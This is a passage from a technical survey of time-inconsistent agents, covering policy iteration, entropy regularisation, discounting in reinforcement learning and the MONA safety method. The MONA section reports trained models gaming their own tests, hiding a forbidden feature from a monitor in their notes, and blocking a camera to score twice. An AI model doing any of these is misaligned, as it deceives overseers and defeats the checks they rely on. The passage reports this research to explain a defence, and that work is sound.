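The standard way to solve such circular equations is policy iteration. It starts with any policy, computes its value, switches every state to the action that looks best given that value, and repeats. In an ordinary decision problem, each round leaves the policy at least as good in every state. Huang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Policy Iteration Achieves Regularized Equilibrium under Time Inconsistency*, point out that this guarantee generally fails for an inconsistent agent, because the goal is an equilibrium rather than a higher value. Each self picks its best reply to the old policy, but all the other selves change their actions in the same round.

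In the growing-prize example with a two-step window, if the initial policy is always to take the prize, waiting is best at every step because the next self would take a larger one. The first update therefore produces the policy of always waiting. But if the next self will wait, waiting now earns nothing inside the window, so the second update restores the policy of always taking. The updates alternate between these two policies forever, and neither is an equilibrium.

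The process also fails to settle from other starting policies, unless the starting policy alternates between taking and waiting from some step onwards. Each update makes the agent take the prize at step t exactly when the old policy waits at step t + 1, so two updates reproduce the original pattern, shifted two steps earlier. The process would always settle if the prize disappeared after some step N. The first round would settle the choice at step N, the second would settle step N − 1, and all the choices would be settled after N rounds.

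The probabilities in the randomised equilibrium come from making every self indifferent. If the agent takes the prize at step t + 1 with probability p, waiting at step t is worth p · (t+1)/(t+2). This equals the present prize, t/(t+1), when

p = t(t+2)/(t+1)² = 1 − 1/(t+1)²

This is the earlier rule of 1 − 1/t², written for step t + 1. The self at step 1 may take the prize or wait. If it waits, the agent collects 0.69 on average, but the self at step 1 counts only the part that arrives by step 2, which is worth 0.5. Policy iteration will not find this equilibrium, because if one self's probability is slightly too high or too low, the self before it is no longer indifferent and chooses one action with certainty.

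Present bias can cause the same problem, as in the earlier example, where a task costs 10 and brings 1 a day. If later selves would do the task at once, each self prefers to leave it for a day, so the update makes every self wait. If later selves would never do it, the update makes every self do it now. In the only equilibrium that treats all days alike, each self does the task with a probability of about 0.80.

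### Rewarding randomness

One way to prevent these jumps is entropy regularisation, which gives the agent a small bonus for spreading its choice over several actions. The bonus is a number λ times the entropy of the choice, which measures how evenly it is spread. The best policy, called a Gibbs policy, then gives each action a probability proportional to e^(value/λ), so a small change in the values causes only a small change in the policy.

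In the growing-prize problem, the prize is close to 1 at late steps. If the next self will take it with probability p, taking it now is better by about 1 − p. With the bonus applied to the present choice only, the agent takes the prize with probability

1/(1 + e^(−(1−p)/λ))

A smaller bonus distorts the problem less but makes the equilibrium harder to reach. With λ = 0.2, repeated updates settle at a probability of 0.76. With λ = 0.1, the equilibrium probability is 0.84, which is closer to the true value of almost 1, but updates that start from "always take" end up alternating between 0.52 and 0.99. These updates settle only if λ is at least about 0.17.

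Cao and Wang (2026), in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, use this bonus to prove that equilibria exist, and study when policy iteration finds them. Their model has no last step and allows infinitely many states, rewards with no upper limit, and an objective that depends on both the date and the state from which the agent evaluates it. Erhan Bayraktar and colleagues had earlier studied models with finitely many states and shown that even these may have no equilibrium without randomisation.

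The existence theorem requires the discount weights to have a finite sum. This holds for a flat window, whose weights sum to H, but not for hyperbolic weights, whose sum is infinite. Rewards may grow with the state, as long as the system tends to return from states where they are very large. The agent must choose its action from a bounded continuous range, and rewards and transition probabilities must change gradually with that action.

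Cao and Wang treat one round of policy iteration as a single mapping, which takes a set of values to a Gibbs policy and then to the values of following that policy. They find a compact, convex set of values that the mapping sends into itself, and show that the mapping is continuous on it. By a standard fixed-point theorem, the mapping leaves some values in this set unchanged, and the Gibbs policy for those values is an equilibrium of the problem with the bonus. Because the same set works for every λ up to 1, they let λ shrink to zero and extract a convergent sequence of these policies. Its limit is an equilibrium of the original problem, possibly a randomised one. The proof does not show how to compute the limit, or that there is only one.

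The convergence theorem for policy iteration makes a much stronger assumption, that the discount weights are an average of geometric weights with no factor above some number ρ₀. Present bias has this form because it mixes the factors 0 and δ. A flat window of two or more steps does not, because any such average that gives weight to tomorrow also gives some to every later date. The convergence theorem therefore does not cover the moving window, although the existence theorem does.

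Under this and some further technical conditions, each round multiplies the distance from the equilibrium values by at most

θ = ρ₀C₁/(λ(1 − ρ₀C₀))

where C₀ and C₁ are constants of the problem. If ρ₀C₀ and θ are both below 1, the iteration converges exponentially and the equilibrium with the bonus is unique. Cao and Wang also bound what any self could still gain, by the original objective, from departing once from the policy of round n. Up to a constant and a weight that depends on the state, the gain is at most

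λ(1 + |ln λ|) + θ^(n−1) · (initial error)

Running more rounds reduces only the second term. A smaller λ reduces the first term but raises θ, and the guarantee no longer holds once θ reaches 1. So for a given ρ₀, the theorem cannot guarantee accuracy beyond a certain level, however long the computation runs.

They illustrate convergence on a problem with six states, actions chosen from a disc, λ = 2.5, and weights of ½ · 0.85ᵏ + ½ · 0.10ᵏ at delay k. The change from one round to the next shrinks roughly exponentially. They do not compute C₀ and C₁ for this problem, so the run does not test the condition on θ.

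Their counterexample is more informative. An agent in a bad state chooses the probability a, between 0 and 1, of leaving it for good. Each step in that state has a cost of 2 + 4a, and there is no cost after leaving. A cost k steps ahead has weight ½ · 0.99ᵏ + ½ · 0.01ᵏ, which is close to a present bias with β = ½, and λ is 0.01. Leaving for certain adds 4 to today's cost, so the agent wants to leave if it values the future cost of staying at more than 4. If its later selves leave almost at once, that future cost is about 3.04, so the agent stays. If they almost always stay, it is between 50 and 51, so the agent leaves. Starting from values of zero, policy iteration soon alternates between these two cases, even though the problem with the bonus has exactly one equilibrium. At that equilibrium, the future cost is about 3.998 and the agent leaves with an average probability just under one half.

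Smaller steps can make the updates settle. In the growing-prize example with λ = 0.1, it is enough for the agent to move only halfway to the new probability each time. This would not be enough in Cao and Wang's counterexample, where a full update turns a small error near the equilibrium into one more than ten times as large, in the opposite direction.

### Continuous time

Economists and financial mathematicians often let the agent act continuously, which complicates the definition of an equilibrium. Hu and Zhou (2025) explain in *Equilibrium Policy on Dividend and Capital Injection under Time-inconsistent Preferences* that changing an action for a single instant has no effect on what follows. The definition therefore uses the present self's gain from departing from the policy for a short time ε, divided by ε. The policy is an equilibrium if the limit of this ratio is zero or negative as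 ε shrinks to zero.

Tomas Björk and Agatha Murgoci turned this condition into a system of equations, the extended Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman system. Let f(t, x; s) be the value that the self of date s puts on everything from date t onwards, if the state at t is x and all selves follow the policy. When the inconsistency comes from discounting alone, the equilibrium action at date t satisfies

maxₐ { r(t, x, a) + Lᵃf(t, x; s) } = 0, with s = t

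Lᵃf is the expected rate at which f changes as time passes and the state moves under action a, with the evaluating date s held fixed. The other equations ensure that f is the correct value of following the policy. In the window recursion, W(H − 1, s′) corresponds to f because it is the value of the future under today's weights, not tomorrow's.

Researchers have mostly solved such systems case by case, by guessing the form of the solution. Hu and Zhou do this for an insurance company that pays dividends and can raise new capital at a cost, using a discount function that represents shareholders with different discount rates. In equilibrium, the company raises capital at the maximum rate when its surplus is low and pays dividends at the maximum rate when its surplus is high. If raising capital costs too much, the company never raises any, and in some cases it always pays dividends at the maximum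 rate, whatever its surplus.

Huang and colleagues replace the guess with policy iteration, adding an entropy bonus and starting from any sufficiently smooth values. Since the values need not improve from round to round, and nobody knows in advance that an equilibrium exists, they measure the distance between the values in successive rounds. They prove that this distance shrinks exponentially, so the values converge, and that the limit gives an equilibrium policy. This also proves that their version of the extended system has exactly one smooth solution. The only earlier convergence result they know of, by Dai and colleagues, covered one portfolio problem and required a starting policy close to the equilibrium.

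Their theorem puts no condition on how strongly the agent discounts. The problem has a fixed end date, unlike Cao and Wang's counterexample, and Cao and Wang cite this difference when they contrast the two results. The other assumptions are restrictive. The agent must know how the system behaves, and it can influence the average direction in which the state moves but not the size of the random noise. Rewards per unit of time must have an upper limit, and the noise must affect the state in every direction. The discount function must be twice continuously differentiable, which excludes a flat window because its weight drops suddenly from 1 to 0. The limit is also an equilibrium of the problem with the bonus, for a fixed λ.

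### Learning without a model

An agent that does not know how its environment works has to estimate all of this from experience. Guo, Huang and Yu (2026), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems*, propose an algorithm for this case that omits the entropy bonus. They argue that Gibbs policies are hard to sample from, and that a small λ may not guarantee a good approximation to the original equilibrium when the agent controls the size of the noise, as in many investment problems.

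Their method rests on a known equivalence. An equilibrium policy is also the optimal policy of an ordinary, consistent problem with a suitably modified reward. For a flat window in discrete time, the modified reward is

r(s, a) + E[W(H − 1, s′) − W(H, s′)]

This subtracts the expected reward H steps from now, which tomorrow's self will count but today's self does not. With this reward the Bellman equation holds again, and its solution is W(H, s). But W depends on the equilibrium policy, so one must already know that policy to write down the problem.

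Guo and colleagues therefore alternate between two stages. In the first, they hold the estimates of the later selves' behaviour fixed, which makes the problem consistent, and improve the policy with a deterministic policy gradient. This method tries actions close to the one the policy gives, estimates how the value changes, and adjusts the policy's parameters to increase the value. In the second, they update the estimates to fit the new policy by evaluating it repeatedly. They prove that these evaluations converge if the system, the rewards and the policy's response to the estimates are all smooth enough. The rewards must change smoothly with the date of evaluation, so the assumptions again exclude a flat window.

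The theorem covers the repeated evaluations inside the second stage but not the alternation between the stages. This gap matters because, in the growing prize example, alternating between a policy and its evaluation can go on forever even when every evaluation is exact. The algorithm averages successive estimates to smooth its updates, which may help for the same reason as halfway steps. It also looks only for deterministic policies, and some problems have no deterministic equilibrium.

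They tested the algorithm on two investment problems with known solutions. In the first, the investor trades off the mean of final wealth against its variance, an objective that is dynamically inconsistent even without discounting. After 10,000 training episodes, the learned policy and its value closely matched the true ones. The algorithm was also faster, more accurate and more stable than a method with randomised policies. The test favoured the algorithm, because the formulas it fitted had exactly the same form as the true solution and only their parameters were unknown.

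In the second problem, an investor with non-exponential discounting tries to track a target. Guo and colleagues used neural networks whose structure reflected the partly known solution, and the results again came close to the theoretical ones. They also trained an agent with exponential discounting on the same task, and its learned policies varied noticeably less from one training run to the next. A designer who is free to choose consistent weights can avoid the extra variation that comes with non-exponential discounting.

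## Reward objectives for learning agents

A reinforcement-learning agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of its rewards weighted by time step. Designers often choose the weights to make the return easy to compute or the learning stable, without asking whether the agent will keep to its plans. Like a saver, an agent is sure to keep to its plan only if the relative weight of any two future steps stays the same as it approaches them.

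### Episodes with a fixed end

Most agents train in episodes. They act for a set number of steps, then the environment resets and they start again. If the return counts every reward up to the end of the episode, the agent has a fixed deadline and its objective passes the test. But the best action may depend on how much time is left, so the agent must have access to that information. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues argued that researchers and the designers of popular benchmarks had largely overlooked this requirement.

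The Last Moment problem is a simple example with two states. In state A, the agent can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can never leave B, and every further step there costs 1. In an episode of ten steps, the best plan is to stay for nine steps and jump on the tenth. An agent that does not know how many steps remain has to treat all ten alike. Jumping at the first opportunity scores 1 − 9 = −8, so its best option is never to jump, which scores 0.

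The time left can also determine how much risk is worth taking. In another of their problems, a car is stuck in a slow queue and must reach an exit before the episode ends. At each step, staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving the car forward one slot. Overtaking has an 80% chance of doing so, but also a 10% chance of causing a crash that ends the episode. With two slots to go and two steps left, the car has a 25% chance of reaching the exit if it stays in the queue and a 64% chance if it overtakes. With a hundred steps left, it will almost certainly reach the exit by staying in the queue. An agent that could see the clock learned to switch between the two actions, while agents that couldn't see it settled on various fixed mixtures of them.

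Pardo and colleagues also added the remaining time to the input of a standard learning algorithm on 19 simulated control tasks, most of them involving robots. This improved scores on several tasks. The difference was largest without discounting, where the algorithm often failed to learn at all without the time input. With it, a one-legged robot learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out to gain distance.

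That fall is optimal if the task really ends at the deadline. Often, however, the designer wants the robot to keep going and resets the environment only to give it more varied experience. The deadline is then part of the training procedure, not the task. In that case, Pardo and colleagues recommend adding an estimate of the last state's value to the return, which serves the same purpose as a terminal cost in receding-horizon control. With this change, the one-legged robot learned to hop for at least a million steps, although its training episodes lasted only 200.

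In a small grid with two goals, an agent's behavior depended on how it treated the time limit. The goals give rewards of 50 and 20, each move gives −1, and every episode lasts at most three steps. An agent whose input included the time remaining went to the nearest goal if it could reach it in time and otherwise stayed where it was. An agent that added the value of the last state to its return headed for the goal worth 50. An agent with neither change always headed for the nearest goal, even when it had too little time to get there.

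### Horizons that slide with the agent

If the clock always reads ten steps, the agent has a moving window. In the Last Moment problem, it stays put at every step, planning each time to jump on the tenth, and never jumps. Its total reward is zero. If the task goes on forever, this is better than jumping. If the clock always reads one step, the agent jumps at once and loses 1 unit of reward at every step from then on.

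De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, proposed agents of this kind. Their purpose was to make learning stable. Many algorithms update the estimated value of a state using the estimated value of the next one, and both estimates come from the same function. An error can therefore feed back into itself and grow without limit. De Asis and colleagues instead learn a separate value for every horizon from 1 to H:

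Q_h(s, a) = E[r + γ · maxₐ′ Q_{h−1}(s′, a′)], with Q₀ = 0

Each value depends only on the one for the next shorter horizon, and the value for horizon 0 is known exactly, so no estimate feeds back into itself. In a test on a well-known seven-state problem where the usual method diverges, the estimates for a horizon of 100 steps converged to the correct value of zero.

The equation is the naive recursion for a moving window, with values learned from experience, so those values may describe behaviour the agent will not follow. Without discounting, such an agent would never take the growing prize, however accurate its estimates.

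In the tests, the length of the horizon mattered more than any change of mind. One test used a maze in which a random move replaced the agent's choice 75% of the time and every step cost 1. The shortest route took 14 steps. With a horizon of 8 the agent did poorly, as we would expect, because every route from the start scores −8. A horizon of 16 worked considerably better than 32 or 48. De Asis and colleagues had expected this, because predictions further ahead are noisier when moves are random. In a simulated lunar landing, an agent with a horizon of 64 improved more steadily than DQN, a standard deep-learning method.

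The agent must make one value update per horizon at every step. If it only predicts the rewards of a fixed policy, it can skip most of the intermediate horizons, which cuts the work to about 2√H operations. If it also chooses its actions, skipping horizons is no longer exact, because the best action may differ between horizons.

The agent could use these stored values to act consistently with almost no extra computation. It would act on Q_H at the first step, Q_{H−1} at the second and so on down to Q₁, then start again at Q_H, which would give it a fixed deadline within each block of H steps. Facing the growing prize, it would collect H/(H+1) at step H. However, it would ignore everything beyond the end of each block, even on the block's last step.

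### Geometric discounting and tasks that need more patience

Under geometric discounting the agent's horizon also slides, but the relative weights of future steps stay the same, so the agent keeps its plans when it re-plans. Hutter points out that the horizon can still be too short, since for any γ below 1 some task requires more foresight. With γ = 0.95, an agent gives up a reward of 1 now for a reward 100 steps away only if the later reward exceeds 169. With γ = 0.99, the later reward needs to exceed only 2.7.

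The same limit affects learning. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. Trying a machine that looks worse lowers the agent's expected payout now but may improve every later choice. An agent that discounts geometrically gives the future only a limited total weight, so even if it reasons perfectly, it may stop experimenting and stay with the worse machine forever.

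Moving γ closer to 1 helps with any particular task, but the limiting policy may be useless. An agent with γ = 0.9 takes the growing prize at step 3. With γ = 0.999 it takes it at step 31, and with γ = 0.99999 at step 316. Each agent collects a prize, but the limit of their policies is to wait forever. Hutter concludes that the designer has to fix γ below 1 in advance and has no general rule for choosing it.

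### A procrastinating agent in a simulator

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, compared discount functions in AIXIjs, a browser-based simulator. Their agent knew exactly how its environment worked, so learning errors could not affect the results. At each step it had two actions. One gave a reward of 4 immediately and sent the agent back to the start. The other gave nothing for five steps in a row and then 1,000 on the sixth. The agent usually planned ten steps ahead and searched for a good plan with random simulations. Over 200 steps, an agent that always took the small reward received 792 in total, and one that always pursued the large reward received 33,000.

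They counted an action as inconsistent if it differed from what the agent had planned for that step one step earlier. This measure misses departures from older plans, but it avoids false alarms from the far end of each plan, where the search was unreliable. Under geometric discounting, they found no inconsistent actions. The agent took the small reward for γ up to 0.4, wavered at 0.5, and worked for the large reward from 0.6 upward.

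Hyperbolic discounting was tested with values of κ from 1 to 3 in steps of 0.2. Only κ = 1.8 produced inconsistent actions, 200 in total. At every step the agent planned to take a reward of 4 now and then spend six steps earning the reward of 1,000, so it never earned the 1,000 and ended with a total of 792.

The reported effect of κ contradicts the paper's formula. With weights of 1/(1 + κD), a larger κ should make the agent less patient, but in the results the agent was short-sighted for κ up to 1.8 and far-sighted above that.

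By the printed formula, moreover, it should have been far-sighted at every value they tried. Even with κ = 3, the 1,000 has a weight of 1/16 and is worth 62.5 at the start, whereas ten small rewards are worth about 7.2. Taking one small reward first is worth only about 57. Waiting a step becomes the best plan when

4 + 1,000/(1 + 6κ) + S > 1,000/(1 + 5κ) + 4/(1 + 6κ) + S

where S is the value of the small rewards that both plans collect at the end of the ten steps. This holds for κ above about 8. An agent with such a κ would make exactly the plan that they observed at 1.8, and would put off the work forever.

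Their other results do not match exact planning either. With geometric weights, the agent should have become far-sighted at γ ≈ 0.36, but it was still short-sighted at 0.4. With power weights of t^(−1.01), where t is the step number, the first large reward was worth about 164 at the start, so the agent should have worked for it immediately. Instead it took small rewards for about 100 steps and finished with 15,412. The search or the program may have departed from the formulas, and the paper does not explain the differences. The run at κ = 1.8 illustrates how an inconsistent agent procrastinates, but the experiment is not evidence about which discount rates cause procrastination.

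In this environment, a flat window of ten steps has room for one large reward and four small ones. They add up to 1,016 in any order, so the agent is indifferent between starting work and waiting. If it breaks ties in favour of the immediate reward, it never starts. A window of twelve steps has room for two large rewards, but only if the agent starts at once, so it does.

### Hyperbolic values from many geometric ones

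The Bellman equation lets a geometric agent learn from one step at a time, but it does not hold for hyperbolic weights. In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) got around this by writing a hyperbolic weight as an average of geometric ones:

1/(1 + κD) = ∫₀¹ γ^(κD) dγ

Values average in the same way, as long as they all refer to the same policy. The agent learns values for a limited number of discount factors and combines them in a weighted sum that approximates the hyperbolic value. At every step it chooses the action with the highest sum.

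One reason to use hyperbolic weights comes from the biologist Peter Sozou. A known, constant risk of dying justifies geometric weights, but if the constant risk is unknown, the agent should average over its possible values. When these follow an exponential distribution with mean κ, the average chance of surviving D steps is the hyperbolic weight 1/(1 + κD).

Fedus and colleagues tested this in a problem where the agent chooses one of several paths. Path i is i² steps long and has a reward of i at the end, and the agent may die on the way. When the risk followed the assumed distribution, the hyperbolic estimates were far more accurate than those from any single γ they tried. Most of this advantage disappeared when they drew the risk from a uniform distribution instead, with a mean squared error of 0.235 for hyperbolic weights and 0.266 for γ = 0.975. The agent makes only one decision in this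 problem, so it has no chance to change its mind.

They then added the method to Rainbow, a strong agent for Atari video games, and the modified agent scored higher than the original in 14 of 19 games. But acting on hyperbolic values rather than geometric ones made no significant difference. The improvement seems to have come from learning many values at once, which probably gave the network a better representation of the game, so the result is not evidence that hyperbolic discounting makes agents better at Atari.

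The agent restarts its discount function at every step, so its objective fails the consistency test. The argument from unknown risk doesn't justify this restart. An agent that has survived for a steps has learned something about the risk, and its chance of surviving another D steps is

[1/(1 + κ(a + D))] / [1/(1 + κa)] = 1/(1 + κ′D), where κ′ = κ/(1 + κa)

The weights are still hyperbolic, but κ falls as the agent ages. If κ starts at 0.05, it should be 0.025 after 20 steps and 0.0125 after 60. Schultheis and colleagues derive the same decline by updating the agent's beliefs about the risk. An agent that follows this rule keeps its plans, as in the earlier example of discounting by the chance of survival. It becomes inconsistent only if it forgets how long it has already survived.

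### Two reward streams with different discount factors

An objective can fail the test even if every part of it passes. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes an agent that chooses between work and play at each step. Work brings a reward of 0.3, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, and play brings 0.5, discounted by a factor of 0.5. The agent's objective is the sum of the two discounted streams.

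For today, play is worth 0.5 and work 0.3, so the agent plays. For tomorrow, play is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and work 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so it plans to work. Work is also worth more on every later day. Its best plan is therefore to play once and then work forever, which is worth 3.2. But tomorrow it faces the same comparison as today, and it plays again. It ends up playing forever, which is worth only 1.0 by its original standard, whereas working forever would have been worth 3.0.

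The two factors do not add up to a geometric one. If a single reward belongs to both streams, its combined weight at a delay of D steps is 0.5^D + 0.9^D:

| Delay | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined weight | 2.00 | 1.40 | 1.06 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Divided by the previous weight | – | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

Under geometric discounting, the last row would be constant. Here it rises towards 0.9, so the agent is less patient about the next few steps than about distant ones, much like a hyperbolic discounter.

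Designers have built agents that discount different rewards at different rates. Fedus and colleagues mention a 2018 method for difficult exploration games that uses one discount factor for the game's own rewards and another for an exploration bonus. An agent that serves several people may also be dynamically inconsistent if some of them are more patient than others.

Pitis proves that the conflict is general. He requires the combined preferences to follow expected utility, to be dynamically consistent, and to rank two courses of action equally whenever every separate objective does. If the reward depends only on the present state and action, no method of combining arbitrary objectives meets all three requirements. To stay consistent with one objective, the agent must use that objective's discount factor, and it cannot use two different factors at once.

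The solution is for the agent to store how much each objective has already been discounted. After each step, it multiplies the weight of play by 0.5 and the weight of work by 0.9. At step 2, play is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and work 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, exactly as in the original plan, so the agent works. At step 3, the values are 0.125 and 0.243. This adds one number per objective to the agent's state, far less than a full record of its past.

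The drawback is that the preferences of the first step decide everything that follows. Pitis considers this a strong argument against setting long-term policy by consistency alone, since later generations should not have to carry out their ancestors' wishes. He suggests two compromises. The agent can reset the weights every N steps, in which case it plays once every N steps. Or it can move the weights slightly towards their initial values at each step, so that the influence of early preferences gradually fades.

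He illustrates the second compromise with an agent that comes to value occasional play during its first ten steps. If it carries its old weights forward unchanged, it plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.200 by the standard of the first step. If it keeps 90% of the old weights at each step, it plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every tenth step, which is worth 3.105. If it keeps none of them, it plays for the first five steps and then every tenth step, which is worth 2.635. A small departure from consistency thus lets the agent respond to its new preferences with little loss of value by the standard of the first step.

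### Adding the elapsed discount to the state

The same method can make the hyperbolic agent consistent. In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) apply it to agents with general discount functions. Let d(t) be the weight of step t, as judged from the start of the episode. The value of an action then depends on the step at which the agent takes it:

Q_t(s, a) = r(s, a) + [d(t+1)/d(t)] · E[maxₐ′ Q_{t+1}(s′, a′)]

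If the agent builds its discount function d(t) from several geometric factors γᵢ with initial weights wᵢ, it uses weights proportional to wᵢ · γᵢᵗ at step t, so that it keeps following the plan that was best at the start of the episode. An equilibrium policy instead takes the agent's later preferences as given. For risk-sensitive objectives, the state also includes a running total of past rewards, because the risk the agent should accept may depend on how much it has already earned.

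They compared the method with a version that restarts its discount function at every step, as the agent of Fedus and colleagues does. The consistent agent did better in 39 of 50 Atari games. Its average improvement was 39.89% and the median 18.14%. For the inconsistent version, they used their own implementation rather than the scores Fedus and colleagues published. Each agent had three runs per game and trained on 40 million frames, a fifth of the usual amount.

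Moghimi and colleagues also trained an agent that could see the step number but still restarted its discount function. The consistent agent did considerably better, so knowing the time does not alone explain the gain. But consistency also makes the agent more patient as the episode goes on. With κ = 1, the first step of delay halves a reward's value under hyperbolic discounting. Ten steps into the episode, the consistent agent reduces the value by only about a tenth for one more step of delay, whereas the agent that restarts still halves it. Points in Atari games count the same whenever the player scores them, so part of the improvement may come from this greater patience.

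Moghimi and colleagues say that their agent captures preference reversals, such as choosing $1 today over $1.10 tomorrow but $1.10 in 366 days over $1 in 365. Both choices compare rewards as seen from the start of the episode. In Halevy's terms, the agent violates stationarity but not time consistency, since it still waits for the $1.10 when day 365 comes.

In endless tasks, the ratio d(t+1)/d(t) under hyperbolic discounting approaches 1 as the agent ages, so the usual proof that the values converge no longer works. Moghimi and colleagues therefore cap the ratio below 1. Once the ratio reaches the cap, the agent discounts geometrically, so a designer still has to choose a γ for the distant future, as Hutter observed for ordinary geometric agents.

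### One-step objectives as a safety measure

A designer may make an agent short-sighted on purpose. Agents sometimes engage in reward hacking, which means that they earn a high reward by doing something the designer did not want. Some hacks take several steps, because an early action makes a later reward easier to obtain. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, propose removing the incentive for such preparation. In their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, training rewards each action only for

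rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer may be a person, a hand-written rule or another AI model, but the approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action. The agent's foresight then comes from the overseer's predictions. A terminal cost works in a similar way, but an engineer is free to estimate it from the real consequences of past actions.

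The first MONA experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, in two-step episodes. The model first wrote tests for a programming problem and received a reward if the tests were valid and correct. It then wrote a program and received a reward if the program passed those tests. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that almost any program could pass, such as tests that all have the same answer. With MONA, it earned less measured reward, but its programs did much better on separate high-quality tests.

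In the second experiment, the same model reviewed loan applications. The applicant's nationality helped predict the loan's outcome, but a monitor checked the model's notes for any mention of it. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in its notes and use it in the final decision. In the third experiment, an agent in a simple grid was supposed to push one block to a target. Ordinary agents learned to block the camera watching the target so that they could score twice. Farquhar and colleagues report that MONA prevented the hack in both cases without giving the overseer a way to detect it.

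The programming task shows how counting one step differs from counting two. Suppose that valid tests earn 1 whether they are thorough or trivial, and that a program then earns an average of 0.6 against thorough tests and 1 against trivial ones. An agent that counts both steps gets 1.6 from thorough tests and 2 from trivial ones, so it writes trivial tests. An agent that counts only the present step is indifferent between them, so an approval bonus of 0.2 for thoroughness is enough to make it write thorough tests. The same bonus would not change the two-step agent's choice, because thorough tests would still give it only 1.8 in total, compared with 2 for trivial ones.

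A one-step objective produces no strict reversals and gives the agent no reason to prepare later rewards or rewrite the objective of its later versions. A two-step window can bring back all three. Farquhar and colleagues prove the point about preparation. At any step, a MONA agent has an incentive to control the present state, the immediate reward and the approval, but nothing that comes later. An ordinary agent also has an incentive to control all later states and rewards.

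The agent's behaviour over many steps can still be inconsistent if the overseer's judgements are. Suppose the overseer looks only two steps ahead and approves of waiting in proportion to the growing prize's value at the next step. Waiting then always scores higher than taking the prize, so the agent waits forever. If the overseer instead weights the whole future geometrically with a factor of 0.9, the agent takes the prize at step 3. The designer still has to choose consistent weights, but for the overseer instead of the agent.

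MONA does not prevent hacks that need only one step, such as flattering the user or misleading the overseer about an action. It may not prevent longer hacks either, since a model may have goals that did not come from this part of its training. Farquhar and colleagues warn that multi-step hacks can return if approval depends on observed outcomes.

The most serious drawback of MONA is weaker performance, because the agent will not learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. The January 2025 MONA paper gives the example of a move AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to top players at the time but turned out to be brilliant. The paper did not recommend MONA for the systems of the day, because their risks still seemed limited. The method was intended for future agents whose plans humans may be unable to evaluate.

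The length of a step also matters. Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment. If one step covers a week of unsupervised work, a one-step agent can do a lot of preparation within it, which makes the overseer's task harder.

### Testing a language model for changes of mind

A language model's choices between rewards at different times may not follow the discount factor used in its training, because the model has also learned from what people write about money and time. Its consistency therefore has to be tested by experiment. The MONA experiments used language models, but they measured reward hacking, not whether a model keeps to its plans.

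Halevy's distinction implies that questions a model answers in a single session can test only stationarity. To test time consistency, the experimenter must have an agent plan for particular dates, let time pass in the task, and offer the same choice again when the agent has learned nothing new. Since models often answer the same question differently, the experimenter should also repeat the question without letting time pass, to see how many reversals are due to chance.

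The experimenter must also decide whether the model can see its first plan. If it can, it may follow the plan simply because it is there, as McClennen's resolute agent would. If the experimenter removes the plan, the model has to decide afresh, like Strotz's consumer. Both versions are informative because companies may deploy agents with or without a memory of earlier work, but a difference in behavior between the two would not show that the model's preferences had changed.

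### The designer's options

Designers of artificial agents can choose the discount weights, which economists who study people cannot do. The table lists the main choices.

| Objective | Does the plan stand? | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline | Yes, if the agent can see the clock | The agent doesn't care what state it leaves behind |
| Geometric discounting | Yes | Some tasks need more patience than any given γ provides |
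| Age-based weights | Yes, if the agent knows its age | The agent may be too short-sighted early on |
| Several discount factors with elapsed weights in the state | Yes | One extra number per objective, and the first step's preferences rule |
| Several discount factors, or hyperbolic weights, restarted at every step | No | The agent may put off valuable work forever |
| Moving window of two or more steps | No | The agent may never collect a reward that improves with waiting |
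| One step plus approval | No strict reversals | The agent is only as far-sighted and consistent as its overseer |
| Equilibrium policy for inconsistent weights | Yes, given what later selves will do | It is hard to compute, and there may be several |

The right choice depends on why the designer wanted a limited horizon. If the task ends on a certain date, the agent should have that date as its deadline and see how much time is left. If the task is ongoing and the window only saves computation, the designer can keep the window and add an estimate of the rewards beyond it. If the aim is to stop the agent from setting up later rewards that nobody has approved, shortening a fifty-step window to five is not enough, because any window longer than one step still gives the agent some incentive to do so.
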